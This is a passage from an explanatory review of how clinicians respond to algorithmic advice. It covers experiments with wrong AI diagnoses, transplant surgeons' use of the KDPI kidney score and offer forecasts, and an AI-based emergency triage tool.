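The dermatologists' final answers were 70% accurate when the AI's advice was right and 44% accurate when it was wrong. But 16 points of that 26-point gap existed before they saw any advice, because they also found the images that the AI got wrong harder. Dratsch and colleagues had only final answers, so their study cannot rule out that part of the gap they found also existed before the advice.

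The table also shows that the dermatologists and the nurses differed less than they appeared to. After wrong advice, 56% of the dermatologists' final answers were wrong, while Choudhury's participants accepted 50% of wrong recommendations. Most of the dermatologists who gave those wrong answers had already been wrong before they saw the advice. Some of the nurses may also have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they would have made it themselves, but nobody asked them for their own diagnosis first.

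The scoring makes the dermatologists look a little more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, even if the dermatologist was simply undecided. A dermatologist who moved from 45 to 58 on a malignant lesion therefore got no credit for moving towards the correct answer.

### Why the results differ

The dermatologists seldom followed their AI, although it was right on 79% of images, while the nurses often followed theirs, which was right on only 48% of cases. The AI's accuracy cannot explain this difference, because if people had matched their reliance to accuracy, the dermatologists would have followed their AI more than the nurses did.

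The difficulty of checking the advice is a more plausible explanation. A dermatologist can look at the lesion again and is used to deciding whether one is malignant. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants, mostly nurses, to assess diagnoses and recommendations for general medical cases, and they state that the task did not test whether participants could diagnose or prescribe independently. Someone without a diagnosis of their own has less reason to reject the one on the screen. In an exploratory analysis of the same data, the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was smaller for cases that participants found difficult. However, clinicians can overestimate their ability to check advice. The dermatologists' firm confidence in their first answers was hardly justified, since they were right only 64% of the time unaided.

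Unlike Choudhury and colleagues, Küper and colleagues also made participants commit to an answer before showing them the advice. The two studies differ in profession, task, accuracy and procedure, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause.

Some errors are also much easier to see than others. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw doses presented as an AI's recommendations, which for two patients were dangerously high or low. They could revise their own prescription, and said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about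 to give it automatically.

In the study by Festor and colleagues, physicians would have stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe recommendations and 29% of its safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion are also counted, 92% of the unsafe recommendations would have met some resistance. These physicians had already chosen a dose, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. The errors were also extreme, which the researchers admit may have made them easier to catch. A BI-RADS category one step too high is less obvious.

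Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice from the physicians' own prescriptions and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations.

Higher stakes might make people more careful, or more anxious to have the machine's support. None of these experiments compared high stakes with low ones, and none put real patients at risk.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

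Experienced clinicians are usually less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still follow some of it. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

Several other studies also suggest that training protects clinicians against wrong advice, but their evidence is weak. In Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 21 clinicians assessed written records of children for autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%, but the reported percentages imply only four such decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports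 a strong protective effect of further training in a breast-imaging simulation, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but it had only 20 participants, all residents.

Findings are less consistent across larger bodies of evidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of the ten that examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of advice, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. On overall performance, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

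One reason for the mixture is that caution leads clinicians to reject good advice as well as bad. The more experienced dermatologists tended to keep more of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, but they also tended to correct fewer of their mistakes when it was right. Both effects were small. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience were about as accurate as those with less, both before and after seeing the advice, so their greater resistance to it didn't reflect a clear advantage in skill, at least on this task.

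Junior clinicians may also deal with doubt differently from senior ones. In the mock intensive-care ward, physicians with less than five years' experience asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. When those requests are counted, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. A junior doctor with someone to ask may therefore be as safe as a senior one. A vignette cannot show this if its only options are "accept" and "reject".

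### Proposed causes

Clinicians may follow wrong advice because accepting it saves the effort of checking it. The most suggestive evidence is an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, which AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers that a typical reader caught fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The AI's reassurance may have made them search less, but the cancers it missed might also have been fainter and so less likely to draw anyone's attention.

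Eye-tracking in the mock ward, however, showed that physicians looked more at the AI's screen when the recommendation was unsafe. They didn't return to the monitor or the patient's chart to find out what was wrong with it. They had already examined the patient and apparently judged the advice against what they remembered. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as output becomes harder to verify. None of the experiments above tested this explanation directly, which would require making the same advice easy to check for some clinicians and laborious for others.

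Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen, even when it is irrelevant. Rosbach and colleagues interpret their pathologists' use of the model as anchoring, but the model's estimates contained real information, so a rational pathologist would also have moved towards them. A clean test would use a number that participants knew to be meaningless. A person's own first answer can also act as an anchor, which may partly explain why so few dermatologists changed theirs.

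Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased the model's influence on pathologists' estimates, but not the number of times wrong advice reversed a correct judgement. In the nurses' experiment, participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations and those without a limit accepted 49.5%, although the two groups saw different cases. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one study outside medicine in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced it. Any general effect is therefore likely to be modest. However, a countdown on a web page doesn't reproduce the conditions of a full waiting room, where a nurse has to deal with interruptions and keep several patients in mind.

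Language models present errors in the same confident prose as correct statements, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". Sánchez considers this a plausible but untested explanation for why clinicians follow wrong advice. In the trial in Pakistan, both groups received advice from the same model, so the difference between them came from the content of the advice, not its style. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give some physicians a wrong diagnosis in polished prose and others the same diagnosis in clumsy notes. Wrong advice can mislead clinicians even without fluent prose. A bare BI-RADS category misled radiologists, and a short label misled the physicians treating invented patients. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians agreed more often with advice that told them what to do than with advice that only described the patient, but that finding is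 about how directive the wording is, not how fluent.

People may also defer because they regard the AI as an authority, but in these studies clinicians' opinions of AI predicted their reliance on it weakly or not at all. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was predicted how they gave the drug. Among the dermatologists, trust predicted reliance but explained only about 6% of the variation.

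Experiments that change what people know about the AI give more support to the idea. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people classifying invented tissue samples. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their first trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings indicated which advice to doubt, so the physicians may have improved while still seeing the model as an authority. In a hospital, the AI's authority can also come from outside the software, for example when a clinician fears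 having to justify disagreeing with the AI in court.

The last common explanation is that clinicians keep following bad advice because they never find out it was bad. Feedback did not solve the problem in either experiment that provided it. Choudhury's participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and lost points for accepting a wrong one, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones. Their trust fell over the 21 cases in one version of the experiment but not in the other. Neither experiment had a comparison group without feedback, so feedback may still have helped somewhat.

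Vinas and colleagues show more clearly that following advice can distort the feedback clinicians get. A physician who withholds a drug on the AI's advice never learns whether it would have worked for that patient. The same is true of a surgeon who declines a kidney.

### From vignettes to the ward

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. The others were 26 surveys and 17 laboratory simulations. Three of the 45 included nurses, and three concerned triage or risk assessment.

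Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, so they test AIs that are wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the nurses' pilot, as were half of those given to the flawed-advice group in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. Participants who see that many errors have good reason to become suspicious. On a ward, a long run of good advice could make clinicians less watchful, as Choudhury and colleagues suggest. Clinicians might then miss a rare error more easily. Vignettes could therefore underestimate the danger of each error, even though they exaggerate how often errors occur.

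Other differences should make clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice on the ward. There they can examine the patient, order another test, wait, ask a colleague or accept only part of a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians often accepted part of the AI's treatment advice or delayed acting on it. The mock-ward study had more of these features than any of the vignettes, and it found the most resistance to unsafe advice. But its errors were also the most blatant, so the realistic setting may not explain the resistance.

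Evidence from actual care shows that clinicians sometimes rely on automated advice too much and sometimes too little. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so the AI made no difference to patients' outcomes.

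Clinicians may follow some wrong advice and still do better overall with the AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and was just as good at clearing women who did not have cancer. We can't tell from these totals how often radiologists accepted the AI's assessment when it had missed a tumour. But the totals do show that the steep drops in the simulated mammography experiment can't be used to predict results in a screening programme, where the AI makes different errors at a different rate.

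Vignettes are a reasonable guide to what can go wrong. They have shown that wrong advice leads clinicians to reverse some correct judgements, that experienced clinicians do this too, and that clinicians may keep a false belief about the AI even when they can see the outcomes. But vignettes can't reliably predict how often this will happen in a particular department. The rate at which clinicians accepted wrong advice ranged from 17% in the mock ward to 50% in the nurses' pilot, so a hospital can't reliably estimate its own rate without studying its staff and tool.

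## Do transplant teams follow the scores and forecasts shown with a kidney offer?

From 20 April to 19 May 2016, a programming error added between 1 and 21 points to the KDPI scores that surgeons across the United States saw with real kidney offers. Doing this deliberately as an experiment would have been unethical, but the episode avoids the main weakness of vignettes because the surgeons were deciding for their own patients.

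### A month of wrong scores

The error came in the last step of the calculation, which uses a table to convert a donor's relative risk into a percentile. The risks were right, but someone had uploaded the wrong table. Stewart, Beck and Kucheryavaya (2016), in *The New Kidney Allocation System (KAS)*, report that the scores were 17 points too high on average. The 930 transplants from that month had a true average KDPI of 46 and a displayed average of 64. Surgeons could still see the donor's correct age, creatinine and medical history, so refusals would have risen only if surgeons relied on the score.

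Nonuse that month was 22.9%, compared with the usual 19.6%. In a fuller analysis published in 2017, Stewart, Garcia, Aeder and Klassen projected that it would have reached 31.4% if the usual link between score and nonuse had held. The share of the projected rise that occurred was therefore:

(22.9 − 19.6) / (31.4 − 19.6) = 3.3 / 11.8 ≈ 28%

This percentage is like a weight of advice for the whole transplant system. 0% would mean that hospitals used kidneys as if the scores had been correct, and 100% would mean that nonuse rose as far as the false scores implied. At face value, 28% suggests that hospitals relied mostly on other information.

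The figure is only a rough measure of deference, partly because one month is a small sample. Stewart and colleagues considered the 22.9% nonuse rate within normal monthly variation. If 930 transplants were 77.1% of the kidneys recovered, there were about 1,200 kidneys, and chance alone could move the nonuse rate about 2.4 points up or down, so the share could be anywhere from 8% to 48%. The true range is wider, because two kidneys from the same donor are often both transplanted or both unused.

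The false scores also changed who received the offers, since the KDPI determines which ranking rules apply. Hospitals transplanted 149 fewer kidneys under the rules for the best fifth than they would have with correct scores, and 121 more under the rules for kidneys above 85%. Adults with the best expected survival received 16.3% of adult transplants, down from 25.5%, while the share of recipients aged 65 or over rose from 18.3% to 25.0% of the total. Both shares returned to about their earlier levels after the correction. Some of the extra refusals may therefore have occurred because surgeons were considering different patients, not because the score had misled them.

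Surgeons' behaviour can also change a lot with little effect on the nonuse rate, because a kidney needs only one acceptance. If each surgeon has a 10% chance of accepting a kidney and a bad score halves that to 5%, the chance that surgeons refuse all of 60 independent offers rises only from 0.2% to 4.6%.

### The 85% line

The rise in 2016 occurred mainly among kidneys that the error pushed above a KDPI of 85%. Their odds of nonuse were 1.46 times the usual odds, compared with 1.06 times for the rest. For a kidney with a 40% chance of nonuse, those ratios would raise the chance to 49% and 41%, respectively. If surgeons had followed the score closely, a jump in KDPI from 40% to 57% should also have led some to decline the kidney. Most apparently disregarded an error of that size unless it pushed the KDPI above 85%.

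Kidney quality does not drop suddenly at 85% on the index. In *Deceased donor kidneys are discarded at higher rates when labeled as high*, Crannell, Perkins and colleagues (2022) explain that the line came from an older system, which put about 15% of donors in a lower-quality category called "expanded criteria". They also point out that when comparing a kidney from the second quarter of the scale with one from the third, the index identifies the one that will fail sooner only 58% of the time.

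The line also moves each year as the comparison group of donors changes. A kidney that scored 85% in 2016 would have scored 80% in 2019. Crannell and colleagues used this change to compare kidneys with similar estimated risk that fell above the line from 2015 to 2017 and below it from 2018 to 2020. Hospitals left unused 44.9% of the 1,186 kidneys with the high-KDPI label and 39.1% of the 1,666 without it.

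The kidneys had the same estimated risk but differed in other ways. In the later years, 9.5% of the donors had hepatitis C, up from 4.2%, and new drugs had made the infection much less of a concern. Hospitals may also have become more willing to use lower-quality kidneys. Crannell and colleagues acknowledge that the effect they found may be due to changes over time rather than the label, although a regression on six years of data showed no trend.

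In the same regression, hospitals transplanted 0.09 fewer kidneys per donor at a KDPI of 86% than at 85%. Crannell and colleagues treat this as a drop at the cutoff, but their estimates fall by similar amounts between scores that share a label, by about 0.10 between 86% and 87% and by 0.11 between 82% and 83%.

Bae and Clemens (2026), in *Diagnostic Thresholds, Written Consent Requirements, and the Utilization of Scarce Organs*, provide better evidence of a jump in nonuse at the KDPI threshold, and an explanation that involves much less deference by surgeons. Using records of all US donors and recipients, they found that nonuse was 2.6 points higher just above the threshold than just below it, among otherwise indistinguishable kidneys. Fewer patients are eligible for kidneys above the threshold because of the written-consent rule. Bae and Clemens conclude that this smaller pool of patients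 accounts for most of the extra nonuse, which leaves less than 1.3 points for all other causes, including surgeons' reactions to the label.

The consent rule also complicates the 2016 result. When the error pushed a kidney over the high-KDPI threshold, patients who had not signed consent for such kidneys were ruled out before their surgeons could assess the offer. The odds ratio of 1.46 therefore combines the effect of the rule with any effect on surgeons' judgement. Patients may not have made a considered choice about consent either. Crannell and colleagues cite interviews in which patients were often confused about what the KDPI meant and whether they had agreed to high-KDPI kidneys.

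A label can also lead people to examine a kidney more closely. Under the expanded-criteria system, a donor's age could decide the label, and Bae and Clemens found that biopsies became much more common at the age cut-offs. Nonuse also jumped at these cut-offs, by 4.0 and 5.4 percentage points. A biopsy provides information that the donor's age cannot, but it can also give a surgeon a reason to refuse a kidney they would otherwise have accepted.

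### Before and after the score appeared

US hospitals first saw the KDPI with kidney offers on 26 March 2012. It did not affect allocation until December 2014, and until then the consent rule still used the older expanded-criteria label. The period in between therefore shows what happened when surgeons saw the score but the rules stayed the same.

Organ procurement staff and others soon complained that merely displaying the score had made lower-quality kidneys extremely difficult to place (Stewart, Samana and colleagues, 2013, *Has Displaying KDPI in DonorNet® Led to a Spike in Discard Rates*). Some of the concern was about legal liability, because a surgeon whose patient did badly after receiving a kidney with a score of 95% might have to explain that number in court.

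National figures did not support the complaints. *Discard of Kidneys at the Margin* (Bae, Massie and Segev, 2015) set out to compare nonuse before and after the change. The full results, published in 2016, showed nonuse of 18.1% in the two years before the score was introduced and 18.3% in the two years after, with no significant change at any level of the KDPI.

They did find that the odds of hospitals leaving a kidney unused rose by 42% (95% confidence interval 7% to 89%) when the donor counted as "standard" under the old system but had a KDPI above 85%. The consent rule cannot explain this rise, because standard kidneys did not require the extra consent at the time. This is probably the best US evidence that a bad score alone can deter surgeons, although a result from a single subgroup may be due to chance. If the effect was real, it harmed patients, because recipients of these kidneys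 had an estimated 23% lower risk of death after two years than patients who stayed on dialysis waiting for a low-KDPI kidney.

Stubblefield (2024), in *Information Processing*, looked at individual offers, where deference should be easier to see. He analysed 27 million offers made to adults between 2010 and 2014. The KDPI formula uses facts that hospitals already had, so he could calculate the score for kidneys that surgeons had considered without seeing it. Before the score appeared, surgeons were about 26 percentage points less likely to accept a kidney at the 90th percentile than one at the 10th, counting provisional acceptances. The gap widened by 1.6 points afterwards, so surgeons had already been distinguishing good kidneys from bad almost as sharply without the score.

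Stubblefield reports a tiny margin of error for the 1.6 points, which is probably an underestimate. The offers came from only 37,546 donors, and hundreds of decisions about the same kidney are not independent observations. He also had no comparison group of hospitals without the score, so anything else that changed in 2012 could have contributed.

His most revealing results compare donors with the same KDPI but different characteristics. The table shows how much more or less likely surgeons were to accept a kidney when the donor had each characteristic. A value of zero would mean surgeons gave that characteristic the same weight as the formula did.

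| Donor characteristic | Before the score appeared (percentage points) | After (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Died of a stroke | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Death declared after the heart stopped | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| Hepatitis C | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Diabetes | −1.3 | −1.5 |

For the first three characteristics, surgeons moved part of the way towards the formula's assessment, although the score gave them no new information about the donor. For hepatitis C, they moved beyond it. For diabetes, they moved slightly away from it, as would happen if some surgeons counted diabetes twice. Stubblefield also suggests that surgeons may have had their own reasons to think the formula underestimated the harm.

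These changes did not clearly cause more kidneys to go unused. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in the chance that nobody would accept any of a donor's kidneys widened by 1.5 points, with an uncertainty range from a 0.5-point decrease to a 3.5-point increase. Stubblefield argues that a slightly lower chance of acceptance at each hospital matters little when a kidney can be offered to hundreds of hospitals.

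The same pattern appeared in Australia, where the effect of showing the score is easier to isolate because the country began showing the KDPI with every offer in 2016 but did not use it in its allocation rules. *Insights into the labelling effect of KDPI reporting* (Sypek, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) found that refusals of kidneys with a KDPI above 80% rose to 1.45 times their previous rate. Refusals rose to 1.22 times their previous rate for mid-range kidneys and did not change significantly for the best fifth. Nonuse did not increase significantly for any group.

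So surgeons in both countries did respond to the score, but most of the kidneys they refused went to other surgeons' patients. The main effect may have been on who received them. In Australia, the higher-risk kidneys went to older recipients than before, with shorter expected survival. Sypek and colleagues think this may be a better use of those kidneys, since an older recipient is less likely to outlive the kidney. If so, some of the extra refusals were appropriate reliance on the score. The refusals also delay placement, but probably not by much when offers go out in batches of a hundred or more. Stubblefield estimates that showing the score added about two offers to the median search for a kidney at the 90th percentile, compared with a kidney at the 10th.

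### Outdated terms in the formula

Until October 2024, the formula multiplied a donor's estimated risk by about 1.20 if the donor was Black and by about 1.27 if the donor had hepatitis C. Its designers had fitted it to transplants from 1995 to 2005. Since then, drugs that cure hepatitis C have made results with kidneys from infected donors similar to those with other kidneys, and race is a poor proxy for the genetic differences that might matter. A surgeon who deferred to the score would have undervalued kidneys from both groups of donors.

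*Transplant surgeons already account for inaccuracies in the Kidney Donor Profile Index* (Guan, Ashlagi and Melcher, 2024) checked whether surgeons correct for errors in the index (KDPI), using records of 88,705 donors from 2015 to 2023. Among kidneys with a KDPI from 35% to 85%, hospitals left 18.0% of those from Black donors unused, compared with 23.8% of those from other donors. Hospitals also used a larger share of Black donors' kidneys in every other KDPI band.

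Surgeons quickly became more willing to use kidneys from donors with hepatitis C. In the same band, 45.7% of these kidneys went unused between 2015 and 2017, about twice the rate for other kidneys. From 2018 to early 2023, 20.5% went unused, slightly below the 23.3% for uninfected donors. The formula's penalty for hepatitis C had not changed, so surgeons must have learned from elsewhere that these kidneys were safe to use. Among kidneys with scores above 85%, however, hospitals still left a slightly larger share of those from infected donors unused.

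Guan and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that surgeons were correcting the score's errors. This evidence is stronger for hepatitis C than for race. If a Black donor and a white donor had the same KDPI, the Black donor had to be younger or healthier to offset the score's penalty for race. A surgeon who ignored the score and looked only at age, creatinine and medical history would therefore also have preferred the Black donor's kidney, without deferring to the score or correcting it.

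When OPTN dropped both terms, it refitted the rest of the formula to transplants from 2018 to 2021. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, compared the year before the revision with the year after. The number of Black donors' kidneys in the best fifth rose from 300 to 711, and the number above 85% fell from 1,519 to 770. The share of kidneys that hospitals transplanted changed as follows:

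| KDPI | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 21–34% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35–85% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86–100% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Hospitals used a larger share of the Black donors' kidneys overall but a smaller share in every band. He and colleagues suggest that "entrenched perceptions" of these donors may persist at transplant centres. But the revision would have produced this pattern even if surgeons' decisions had stayed the same. It moved the best of the Black donors' kidneys in each band up to the next one, where they were weaker than the kidneys already there. The average chance of use can then fall in both bands even though each kidney's chance is unchanged.

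The counts give a rough estimate of how far kidney use followed the new scores. If hospitals had kept using each donor group's kidneys at the old rate for each score band, they would have used 75.9% of Black donors' kidneys and 68.6% of other donors' kidneys after the revision. The rate for Black donors' kidneys would have gone from 3.2 percentage points below the rate for the others to 7.3 points above it, a change of 10.5 points. The actual change was 2.6 points, about a quarter of that.

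This share is close to the 28% from the 2016 error, but that may be chance. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 4% to 45%, and the new scores changed the order of offers as well as what surgeons saw. In 2016 the scores were wrong, so it was good that kidney use only partly followed them. In 2024 the scores had improved, but hospitals had less to gain because they had already been allowing for some of the old formula's faults.

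An earlier study, *Early evaluation of temporal trends in discard of deceased donor kidneys* (Oki, Ray and colleagues, 2026), found no significant change in nonuse between the seven months before the revision and the six months after it, either overall or for Black or hepatitis C-positive donors. Hepatitis C was a statistically significant risk factor for nonuse only before the revision, but that result barely reached significance, so the difference is weak evidence that its effect changed. He and colleagues studied a longer period, but they caution that other policies changed during it, including federal action in August 2025 on kidneys placed out of sequence.

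Because the KDPI is a percentile, correcting it to lower the scores of Black and hepatitis C-positive donors raised the scores of the remaining donors. This made their kidneys look worse, although the kidneys had not changed. Guan and colleagues accept a percentile for national allocation but argue that the decision to accept a kidney should depend on absolute information about it.

### Forecasts of the next offer

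The KDPI describes the kidney on offer, but whether to refuse it also depends on what the patient can expect afterwards. Stubblefield cites research in which the median patient who died on the waiting list had already had 16 offers declined. Surgeons have more reason to give weight to a forecast of the next offer than to the KDPI, because the forecast could give them new information, while the KDPI summarizes facts already on the screen.

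McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance*, showed 53 transplant professionals simulated kidney offers in an online application and varied the information that came with them. Participants agreed with one another more and felt more confident when they saw forecasts of the time to a better offer and of the patient's risk of death. A graph of the patient's mortality if the team accepted or refused the offer sped up their decisions but did not change them. Describing the risk as a loss instead of a gain also increased agreement and confidence.

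The experiment was part of developing the tool that UNOS later released. According to OPTN's *Predictive Analytics in DonorNet®*, the participants, who saw 16 simulated offers, included 21 surgeons and 25 coordinators and administrators. The results may therefore not describe surgeons in particular.

McCulloh and colleagues suggest that forecasts may improve the quality of decisions. Agreement and confidence are weak evidence of that, because people who defer to the same forecast will agree whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a kidney is the patient's best chance and six out of ten surgeons would accept it, but all ten decide to wait because of a mistaken forecast. Agreement rises from 60% to 100%, but the number of good decisions falls from six to none. A more direct test would include some misleading forecasts, as the experiments with wrong diagnoses did, and check whether participants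 became just as confident in those.

More agreement still has some value, since a patient's chance of a transplant should not depend on who is on call. *DonorNet and Biases in Decision-Making*, an earlier simulation by Stewart, Lindemans and colleagues, found that the individual doctor influenced acceptance as much as the donor's age or creatinine did. In a typical pair of doctors, the less willing one's odds of accepting were about half the other's, so if the more willing doctor had a 50% chance of accepting an offer, the other had about a 32% chance. An accurate forecast could reduce such differences by bringing both doctors closer to the right answer.

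But disagreement among surgeons also keeps kidneys from being discarded. If each of 20 surgeons independently has a 10% chance of accepting a kidney, the chance that at least one will accept it is 88%. If all 20 rely on the same forecast and it is unfavorable, all 20 may refuse. The refusals that followed the KDPI's introduction probably did little harm because surgeons still differed enough for someone else to accept. A forecast that made surgeons agree much more often would weaken that protection, and its errors would affect every hospital at once.

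The evidence from real offers comes from a 2022 pilot in which fifteen transplant programmes saw the forecasts on the mobile version of DonorNet, the software through which hospitals receive offers. According to UNOS, their acceptance rate for offers viewed there rose from 16.8% to 19.7%, about one extra acceptance for every 34 offers.

Each programme was matched with a control programme that did not have the forecasts but had a similar location, number of transplants and racial mix of patients. UNOS reports that the tool also increased acceptance in a risk-adjusted comparison with these controls, but does not give the controls' rates. Even with matching, programmes willing to join a pilot may already have been trying to accept more kidneys. The starting acceptance rate of 16.8% was also far above the roughly 1% that Martinez and colleagues found across all US offers, so staff were probably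 opening only the more promising offers on their phones. If the forecasts changed which offers they opened, the acceptance rate could have risen without any surgeon deciding differently.

If the tool did cause the increase, the surgeons may have been deferring to the forecast or using it well. A surgeon who learns that a patient will probably wait two years for a better kidney has good reason to accept the current offer. A user of the tool at Scripps Green Hospital told UNOS that the forecasts had shown a chance to spare a patient six months to more than a year of waiting. But the tool shows a curve for the patient's survival without a transplant and none for survival with the offered kidney. This makes the danger of refusing easier to see than the danger of accepting, which would encourage surgeons to accept even when they should refuse.

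OPTN also warns that the forecasting models don't adjust for smaller hospitals and leave out some factors that give patients priority, such as having once donated an organ. A past donor may therefore get another offer sooner than forecast, and a surgeon who trusts the forecast could accept a poor kidney unnecessarily. The models also don't account for some changes in patients' health over time, and OPTN says they will have to be rebuilt when the allocation system changes. The forecasts could also become less accurate because surgeons follow them. Patients receive offers partly because surgeons refused those kidneys for patients higher on the list. If surgeons start accepting more of them, patients further down will wait longer than a forecast based on past data predicts.

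UNOS made the tool available nationally in January 2023. It added the tool to the desktop version of DonorNet in February 2024 (UNOS, *Now available*, 2024). By then, UNOS had revised the model at least twice since the pilot began, so the pilot's results apply mainly to an earlier version.

UNOS designed the tool to increase acceptance, and the pilot measured acceptance. A higher rate helps patients overall only if it saves kidneys that would otherwise go unused, or gets kidneys to patients sooner or to patients who benefit more. If a pilot hospital accepts a kidney that the next hospital would have taken, one patient gains at another's expense. In the KDPI studies, a change in surgeons' willingness to accept offers had little effect on nonuse, which is a reason to doubt that raising acceptance would save many kidneys. A model that routes hard-to-place kidneys to willing hospitals would address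 nonuse more directly. To find out whether the forecasts help patients, researchers would need to follow patients whose surgeons accepted, patients whose surgeons refused, and those next in line for the same kidneys.

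## What happens when triage nurses are shown a recommended priority level?

The kidney forecasts leave the decision to the surgeon, but some triage software shows nurses a recommended acuity level. Researchers at Yale and Johns Hopkins built one such tool, and three emergency departments in one US health system adopted it between May 2021 and April 2023. The departments' records cover nurses triaging real patients on ordinary shifts, a setting that very little research on AI diagnosis examines.

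### How three risks become one level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates three probabilities after the nurse enters the usual triage data: that the patient will need critical care (defined as going to intensive care or dying in hospital), that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them. The software uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, current medical problems and five vital signs. It makes its estimates with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each hospital has a version fitted to its own patients.

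The software then recommends level 1 or 2 if the patient's risk of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on thresholds for the chance of admission. Suppose a hospital set the threshold for level 2 at a 5% risk of critical care, and the threshold between levels 3 and 4 at a 10% chance of admission. A patient with a 7% risk of critical care would get level 2. A patient with a 1% risk of critical care, no prospect of surgery and a 6% chance of admission would get level 4.

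The Emergency Severity Index separates levels 3 to 5 by how many resources the patient will need, not by the chance of admission. A patient who needs blood tests and a scan but will almost certainly go home is a level 3 under the index and could be a level 4 under the tool. A nurse who accepts the tool's recommendation is therefore also accepting a slightly different definition of level 4.

The recommendation comes with a reason in plain language. To produce it, the software calculates Shapley values, which take the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average patient's and divide it among the inputs. If the average risk is 2% and this patient's is 7%, a low oxygen reading might account for three of the five extra percentage points and age for the other two, so the screen would show oxygen and age as the reasons. Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies in *AI-enabled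 decision support systems for patient triage* and found that clinicians prefer summaries like this to technical charts. But the reason covers only the model's inputs, which don't include the fact that the patient is grey and sweating. Hong and colleagues found that clinicians distrust triage tools partly because the tools miss non-verbal cues.

The nurse records whether they agree with the recommendation and enters a level, which can differ from the tool's.

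### Six months before and six months after

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, compared the 180 days before each department started using the tool with the 180 days after. Nurses' assignments over the 174,648 visits changed considerably, as counts from Levin and colleagues show:

| Acuity level entered by the nurse | Before | After |
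|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (high) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 (low) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Among patients who turned out to need critical care, the share nurses had placed in level 1 or 2 rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. Nurses gave a smaller share of all patients a high priority level, so they had not simply raised everyone's priority. The share placed in level 1 or 2 did not change significantly among patients who needed emergency surgery.

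The median stay in the departments also fell, from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

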